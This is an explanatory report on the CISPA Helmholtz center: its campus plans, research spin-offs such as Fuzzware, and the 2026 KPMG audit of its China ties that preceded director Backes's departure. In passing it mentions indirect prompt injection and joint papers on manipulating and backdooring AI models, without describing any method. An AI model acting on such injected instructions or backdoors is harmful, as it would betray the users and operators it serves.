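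The February announcement also gives a figure of more than 1,600 people for the whole campus. CISPA does not break this number down, but it fits just over 1,000 people on the Research Campus and 600 on the Venture Campus. The lower figure of 900 comes from the text for construction companies and refers to workplaces in the research buildings. CISPA can have more employees than workplaces, since student assistants and part-time staff can share desks and some groups work in other cities. The figure of 900 could also come from an earlier version of the plan.

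The Research Campus will have room for more than 1,000 employees, but CISPA does not have the money for that many. It had 725 in April 2026 and would have to add about 100 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2028, almost twice as many as it added in 2025. The large funding increase agreed in June 2026 is not due to start before 2029, so the campus will probably open with empty desks.

The 2026 special audit has not led to any publicly announced change in the construction plans. Backes's departure in September probably matters little for the Research Campus, which is covered by an agreement between two governments. The Venture Campus is more exposed because Backes started the private initiative himself and the investors have not announced a budget or a start date. However, Peter Gross Bau has its own reason to continue because it already owns the land.

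### From research result to company

CISPA considers turning research into products one of its core tasks and runs an incubator, a program that helps founders set up a company. Founders can get support before the St. Ingbert site is finished. On its incubator blog, CISPA describes Halle4, in the middle of Saarbrücken, as a meeting place for founders and reports on events where startups can meet investors and medium-sized companies.

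One company on the blog is sequire technology, which CISPA credits with discovering indirect prompt injection, the attack on AI systems described in the previous section. Another spin-off, Fuzzware, is a clearer example of a company emerging from research. Its co-founder Tobias Scharnowski told its story in the Helmholtz Association's *We Did Not Want Our Research to Remain on the Shelf*.

Scharnowski had no plans to found a company when he set out in 2019 to find security holes in embedded systems, the small computers inside cars, insulin pumps and charging stations. The usual method for ordinary software is fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software a huge number of different inputs and monitors it for crashes and other odd behavior. A crash often points to a mistake that an attacker could exploit.

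This is difficult with embedded software, because it runs only on its own hardware. It constantly reads values from sensors, buttons or radio chips. An ordinary computer lacks these parts, so the software soon gets stuck. Fuzzware's method automatically recreates the missing hardware in digital form, which is called rehosting, so that the software runs without the device.

Rehosting also allows far more tests. Suppose a fault appears only with one particular four-byte value. There are about 4.3 billion four-byte values, so one device testing 1,000 per second needs about 50 days to try them all. A thousand simulated copies running at the same speed need a little over an hour. Real fuzzers select inputs more efficiently than this, but they also benefit from running many copies at once.

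The researchers noticed that the method worked well in practice, that many embedded systems were still very vulnerable, and that few tools existed for testing them systematically. Scharnowski believes that methods in scientific papers do not become products by themselves, so he and Simon Wörner founded Fuzzware to turn theirs into a product.

Before founders can sell such a product, they have to settle who owns it. Under German law, the economic rights to software that employees write as part of their job generally belong to the employer, who can also claim their inventions in return for reasonable compensation. Founders who want to use work they did at CISPA therefore usually need to license or buy the rights from the center. Researchers who want a patent in Europe normally have to apply before they publish the idea. Once a paper is out, competitors can read how the method works, and the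 startup's main advantage is its finished code and its experience.

Finally, startups need funding until their revenue covers their costs. Saarland's Transformation Fund may support spin-offs from research institutions, including preparations for founding them. For private capital, CISPA pointed to a €50 million "CISPA fund" that the Frankfurt company Sustainable & Invest had launched around the time of the plans for the development company. CISPA did not say how much of the €50 million had gone to startups.

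The 800 jobs at the Alte Schmelz were a forecast for a project that the state has since given up, and the 600 workplaces at the freight station are desks for companies that have yet to move in. In its announcements about the campus, CISPA does not say how many spin-offs it has produced, how much money they have raised or how many people they employ. Fuzzware and sequire technology show that CISPA research can lead to companies, but two examples are little evidence of how often this happens.

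### What it could mean for Saarland

Saarland hopes that research will replace part of its shrinking industry. It cited developments at the tire maker Michelin and the car supplier ZF to justify the Transformation Fund. CISPA would contribute far fewer new jobs than the 1,000 planned for the Research Campus, because most of those jobs already exist and will only move there from a neighboring town. The gain compared with April 2026 would be about 275 jobs.

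For the state, the better argument is federal money. If the additional €45 million a year comes and the usual 90/10 split applies, the federal government will pay about €40 million of it. After about nine years, that would total more than Saarland's €350 million for the building. Not all of it would stay in the state, but much would go into salaries there.

The effect of the Venture Campus is much harder to predict, because office space alone does not create companies. The state, at least, carries less of the financial risk than it would have at the ironworks, where it would have paid to prepare the land whether or not enough companies came. Peter Gross Bau and its partners would bear the loss if the offices at the freight station stayed empty.

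## What did the 2026 special audit find, and why did the founding director leave?

In September 2026 the accounting firm KPMG concluded that CISPA had protected its data and business secrets poorly and had worked with risky partners from China. KPMG could not establish whether any sensitive knowledge had gone to China. Michael Backes, whom the shareholders had released from his duties in June, left the center within days.

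The full report is secret. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the federal research ministry, which represents CISPA's main funder and shares responsibility for supervising the center. The ministry therefore has a stake in how people judge the affair.

### The allegations of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the business daily Handelsblatt reported on CISPA's ties to China. *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions from Green politicians to the federal government, says the article covered research projects, joint papers and guest stays with possible security implications. According to *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor* (Löw, 2026), Handelsblatt found the cooperation worryingly close and wrote that sensitive data and know-how on AI and cybersecurity could have flowed to China. Some researchers allegedly had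 links to Chinese universities close to the military, Deutschlandfunk reported in July in *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026).

Handelsblatt also counted 18 people of Chinese origin among the 19 members of a group working on IT security, privacy and AI. Another group, on machine learning and privacy, consisted entirely of Chinese scientists. Asar and colleagues identify the group of 19 as Backes's own. The newspaper pointed out that a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services if necessary.

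These numbers are not evidence that any of the researchers did anything wrong. The law covers every Chinese citizen, including the great majority whom no intelligence service has ever contacted, so being subject to it does not indicate that someone is a spy. Origin is also not the same as citizenship. Even *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (Rupp, Jünger et al., 2026), a list of questions from the far-right party AfD that repeats the counts, says only that the law *can* oblige people to cooperate.

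Asar and colleagues asked the government what selection procedure had produced such groups, a fair question given the counts. A professor who recruits through former students and their universities can end up with such a group unintentionally. But a group that depends on a single network of contacts is easier for a foreign state to influence, and the center's managers are responsible for preventing that.

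Asar and colleagues raised two further points that have nothing to do with anyone's origin:

- **Chinese money.** They asked whether funds from Chinese state research programs had reached CISPA directly or indirectly, and on what conditions. They also asked how many CISPA researchers had scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, a state body whose rules, they wrote, require loyalty to the state.
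- **Sensitive papers.** Some joint papers dealt with manipulating AI models, with backdoors, or with weaknesses in firmware, the software built into devices. The Greens wanted to know whether anyone had checked them against export control law before publication.

The EU's export rules cover dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. They exempt basic research and information that is already public, so a published paper normally needs no license. Unpublished code or technical help for a partner may need one. Security researchers publish papers on attacks because defenders can also use them.

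### Backes steps aside

Within a day, the federal research ministry promised a quick investigation and demanded an explanation from CISPA, according to *Forschungsministerium verlangt Aufklärung von Cispa* (2026).

On 22 June the shareholders (the federal government and Saarland) decided to commission an external review. They also released Backes from his operational duties until the review was complete, to rule out any appearance of a conflict of interest. According to CISPA's *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026), the release was revocable and he kept his appointment as scientific director. In the same statement, CISPA said Backes supported the step and welcomed the review. The center's cooperation with China was also paused that day.

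Backes had a conflict of interest whether or not he had done anything wrong, because the auditors had to examine his own research group and needed documents and answers from employees who reported to him.

CISPA named no stand-in. Kevin Streit, the only other manager, presumably took over the daily running of the center. As an administrator, he could sign contracts and manage the budget, but he could hardly replace Backes in recruiting scientists and setting the center's scientific direction.

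Politicians from several parties supported an investigation. Saarland's minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, wanted outside experts to clear up the allegations quickly, according to news.de's *Rehlinger*. Security politicians from the conservative CDU/CSU and the Greens were concerned about CISPA's cooperation with China, according to *Sicherheitspolitiker besorgt über China-Kooperation von Cispa* (2026).

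The shareholders chose a forensic team from KPMG. Forensic auditors look for traces of misconduct in emails, contracts and computer records, whereas ordinary auditors mainly check whether a company's accounts are correct. Handelsblatt reported that someone who had investigated Wirecard, the payments company that collapsed in 2020 after an accounting fraud, would examine the cooperation with China. The government told parliament that the audit should establish to what extent information had flowed from CISPA to China, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sonderprüfung zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum* (2026). KPMG was unable to establish this.

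### Warnings since 2023

The ministry had probably received a warning about CISPA before the Handelsblatt report. Asar and colleagues conclude from one of the ministry's answers in parliament that the security authorities told the ministry in 2023 of continuing concerns about CISPA. CISPA was then asked for a research security strategy, a plan to protect its work from espionage and unwanted transfer of knowledge.

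CISPA first presented the strategy to its supervisory board on 10 June 2026, more than two years after the warning and eight days before the article appeared. The ministry said CISPA had to put the strategy into practice at once and bring a schedule with concrete milestones to the next board meeting.

On 2 June, before the board had seen the strategy, the ministry and Saarland had promised CISPA the permanent increase of around €45 million a year. Asar and colleagues asked whether the ministry knew at the time that, according to press reports, the security authorities had fundamental concerns that CISPA had not dispelled.

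CISPA took years to produce a plan that a center for information security should have been able to write quickly. The ministry could have insisted on one, since it negotiates the center's budget every year, but it offered more money first.

When a Green member of parliament asked how the government oversees CISPA, the ministry cited the supervisory board, the scientific advisory board, the yearly check on how CISPA spends its grants, and prevention work by the interior ministry, the domestic intelligence service and the federal police. But a check on spending does not show who can log in to a research network, and scientific advisers mainly judge the quality of research.

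### What KPMG found

KPMG delivered its 400-page report on 22 September, three months after the shareholders ordered the audit. The next day the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, informed the research committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The main findings are compared with the press reports below.

| Subject | Allegation in June | KPMG's conclusion, as made public |
|---|---|---|
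| Leak of knowledge | Sensitive data and know-how could have flowed to China | Neither confirmed nor ruled out |
| Chinese partners | Worryingly close cooperation | CISPA cooperated and published with risky people and institutions from China |
| Protection of data | Sensitive work at risk | Inadequate; a leak was possible at any time |

According to Löw, the audit left open whether there had been a leak because the data available at CISPA did not allow a reliable conclusion. The auditors were able to examine access to the research network, and they found that security-relevant knowledge could have left the center at any time. Bär said that, figuratively speaking, its doors had stood "wide open".

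Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer (2026) report in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* that the auditors also found shortcomings in the center's leadership. They cite the journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda, who blogs about education and research policy. By his account, CISPA's organization and technical measures were "in no way" sufficient to protect business secrets from unauthorized transfer abroad.

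To prove a leak, investigators usually need records of who opened or copied which files, when, and where the data went. Rupp and colleagues had asked in August whether CISPA logged access to its source code and research data, and whether it had software to detect mass downloads. If a network keeps few such records, or deletes them after some weeks, a copy made two years ago leaves almost no trace. Even good records may not help when the person copying a file works on the project and opens it every day, and there is no record of knowledge that someone takes away from memory.

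The result is therefore weak evidence either way. Bär's critics can fairly say that KPMG found no proof of the central suspicion after three months of work. But with such poor data, KPMG would probably have reached the same conclusion even if someone had taken a few files. The finding about weak protection is much firmer, because auditors can test a network's access rules directly.

CISPA publishes most of its results, so Chinese researchers can already read them. The risk of theft concerns what is not public: newly discovered security holes that manufacturers have not yet fixed, unpublished code, and confidential data from companies or authorities. Asar and colleagues asked whether CISPA had worked with the federal Cyber Agency or the armed forces' cyber command, whose projects could be especially sensitive.

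None of this contradicts the top grade of 2025, which the reviewers gave for research.

### Backes's departure

On 24 September, the day after Bär's appearance in the committee, Rhein-Zeitung reported that Backes was leaving CISPA.

The shareholders had released Backes from his duties only until the end of the review. Once they had the report, they had to reinstate him or part with him, and after the minister's remark about open doors, a return was hardly realistic. The findings on data protection and leadership are therefore the most likely reason for his departure, as KPMG did not prove a leak. The timing alone does not show whether he resigned, agreed to go or was removed, and it is not an admission of guilt.

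Backes answered his critics in a LinkedIn post, which Henschel and colleagues quote. He wrote that people have different ideas of how research works. He said the public should know that exchanging information is the main purpose of a scientific cooperation that both sides deliberately entered, and that such an exchange is neither a mistake nor a violation.

This is a good reply to part of the criticism. Two groups that write a paper together have to share ideas, data and code, and this is not a leak if the center approved the project. The reply is much less convincing on the findings about the network. Researchers can only share something deliberately if the center controls who has access to it, and according to KPMG, it did not control access well enough. The reply also does not address whether CISPA should have entered some of the partnerships.

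Siegfried Dais, the former Bosch manager who had chaired the Helmholtz commission on CISPA's admission, resigned from the supervisory board in protest. He called the shareholders' treatment of Backes "probably not in keeping with the rule of law", according to the Wiarda-Newsletter (2026) of around 1 October. A second member of the eight-person board also resigned in protest.

Dais's criticism carries some weight because he knew the center from the inside and, as an unpaid member, had no salary at stake. But he was not neutral, because he belonged to the body that was supposed to supervise Backes, and the audit reflected badly on its work too.

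In the same newsletter, Wiarda writes that an example was made of one institution. There were serious accusations, the director was quickly released from his duties, and months of investigation produced no proof of the main suspicion. His description is accurate, but it leaves out that the shareholders could not have known the result in June. Releasing a director during an investigation is a normal precaution. Whether they treated Backes fairly depends more on what they did after the report arrived and whether he had a chance to respond to its findings.

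### Who controls CISPA now?

According to Markus Weißkopf of the trade publication Research.Table, whom Henschel and colleagues cite, power has moved since summer 2026 from the center's managers to its shareholders and thus to politicians. The federal government wants to keep the center and is reorganizing it with Saarland.

Bär announced that her ministry would again fill its seat on the supervisory board itself. This should give the ministry earlier and more direct information, and it will make it harder for the minister to say she did not know of a problem.

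The other change is more controversial. The Wiarda-Newsletter reports, citing documents, that weeks before the audit ended, the federal government and Saarland widened their own powers by cutting the supervisory board's rights.

The shareholders were probably entitled to change the rules. They are the highest body in a German limited company, and CISPA's board exists only because of the articles of association, which the shareholders can change with a sufficient majority. The objection is that if they changed the rules before they had the auditors' findings, those findings cannot have been the reason.

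The ministry first explained the step at some length in October. It cited good governance, but left questions open and contradicted itself, according to the mid-October Wiarda-Newsletter (2026).

The ministry has a reasonable case. The two governments pay for the center and have to answer for it in parliament, and in a crisis they may not want to wait for a board that normally meets only twice a year. But a supervisory board with members from science and industry protects a research center from political pressure. If the shareholders take over the board's decisions, nobody independent is left to object when they make a mistake. Judging by its answers in parliament, the ministry had known of the concerns since 2023, so giving it more power might not have prevented the problem.

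### The dispute over research security

The debate soon went beyond Saarbrücken. On 16 July Handelsblatt reported on other leading German researchers with delicate contacts in China. In August, Asar and colleagues also asked about German scientists at Icasse 2026, an aerospace conference in Hong Kong that the Moscow Aviation Institute had helped organize. The conference topics included controlling drone swarms. After the audit, politicians from the Social Democrats (SPD), the CDU and the Greens called for a nationwide review of research security, according to *Politiker fordern Sicherheitschecks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026).

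Bär argues that the case shows an urgent need for more professional research security across German science, above all in research with both civilian and military uses. Her argument does not depend on a proven leak, because an institution that cannot tell whether anyone has taken its secrets already has a serious problem.

The China expert Alicia Hennig thinks academic culture is part of the cause. In an interview for *What Does the CISPA Case Tell Us About Research Security* (2026), from the Swedish think tank Institute for Security and Development Policy, she described a certain inertia in dealing with geopolitical risks, particularly in academia, where the ideal of open science still prevails.

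The governing coalition parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, disagree on how far the state should go. In October an unpublished ten-point plan by the CDU/CSU parliamentary group began to circulate. Wiarda called it an attack on the autonomy of research institutions and a challenge to the traditional relationship between the state and science. He also said it conflicted with the May 2025 recommendations of the German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments.

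The SPD group responded with its own paper. According to the Wiarda-Newsletter, the group also wants more binding rules and a bigger role for the security authorities, but it sets much stricter limits on state intervention and prefers to judge each case by its risk.

Suppose a German group wants to work with a Chinese university to study how ordinary people understand browser warnings. A case-by-case check would probably allow the project because the subject is harmless and the results will be public. The same check would probably reject a project on security flaws in the firmware of industrial equipment with a university that also works for the Chinese military, whereas a general ban on Chinese partners would stop both projects.

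Case-by-case decisions require staff who can assess individual researchers and projects, and a small institute may have none. Research organizations can look up a university in the China Defence Universities Tracker, an Australian database of links between Chinese universities and the military, but a rating for a whole university reveals little about a single researcher or project.

A new National Platform for Research Security could help here. Its steering committee was due to meet for the first time in mid-October, and the government had announced a service office for the fall. In August, Asar and colleagues asked how many of the office's posts were filled.

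Strict rules also have a drawback for Germany. The government is trying to attract researchers from abroad through its "1000 Köpfe Plus" program, which had approved 310 applications by 22 June. If Chinese scientists come under suspicion because of their nationality, many good ones will go elsewhere, and German groups will lose people they need for the research they want to protect.

### Secrecy and the bill

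Bär said that, after a legal review, the full report had to be classified as "VS-Vertraulich", the second-lowest of Germany's four secrecy levels. The Bundestag research committee discussed the affair again on 7 October, but nothing about the discussion became public. Ronzheimer (2026), in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*, described rapidly growing secrecy in German research policy and reported that the opposition objected to it.

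There are good reasons to keep parts of the report secret. A detailed description of an open network would help attackers, and the auditors may have written about employees who have a right to privacy. But the ministry could still publish a summary without those parts, which outsiders could compare with the minister's account.

The audit had cost the federal government €1,714,544.18 by late November, or about 3 percent of CISPA's institutional funding in 2025, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung*. The cost figure comes from the government's answer to a question from the Greens. The government classified parts of that answer about its role as a shareholder, with the research ministry citing the welfare of the state.

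Ayşe Asar, the Greens' spokeswoman on research policy, accepted secrecy where security interests or personal rights are at stake, but said it must not block information about the state's own actions. Her objection is strongest on the period before June 2026, because what the ministry knew in 2023 and what it did about it concern the ministry's own work, which KPMG's findings about CISPA's network do not cover.
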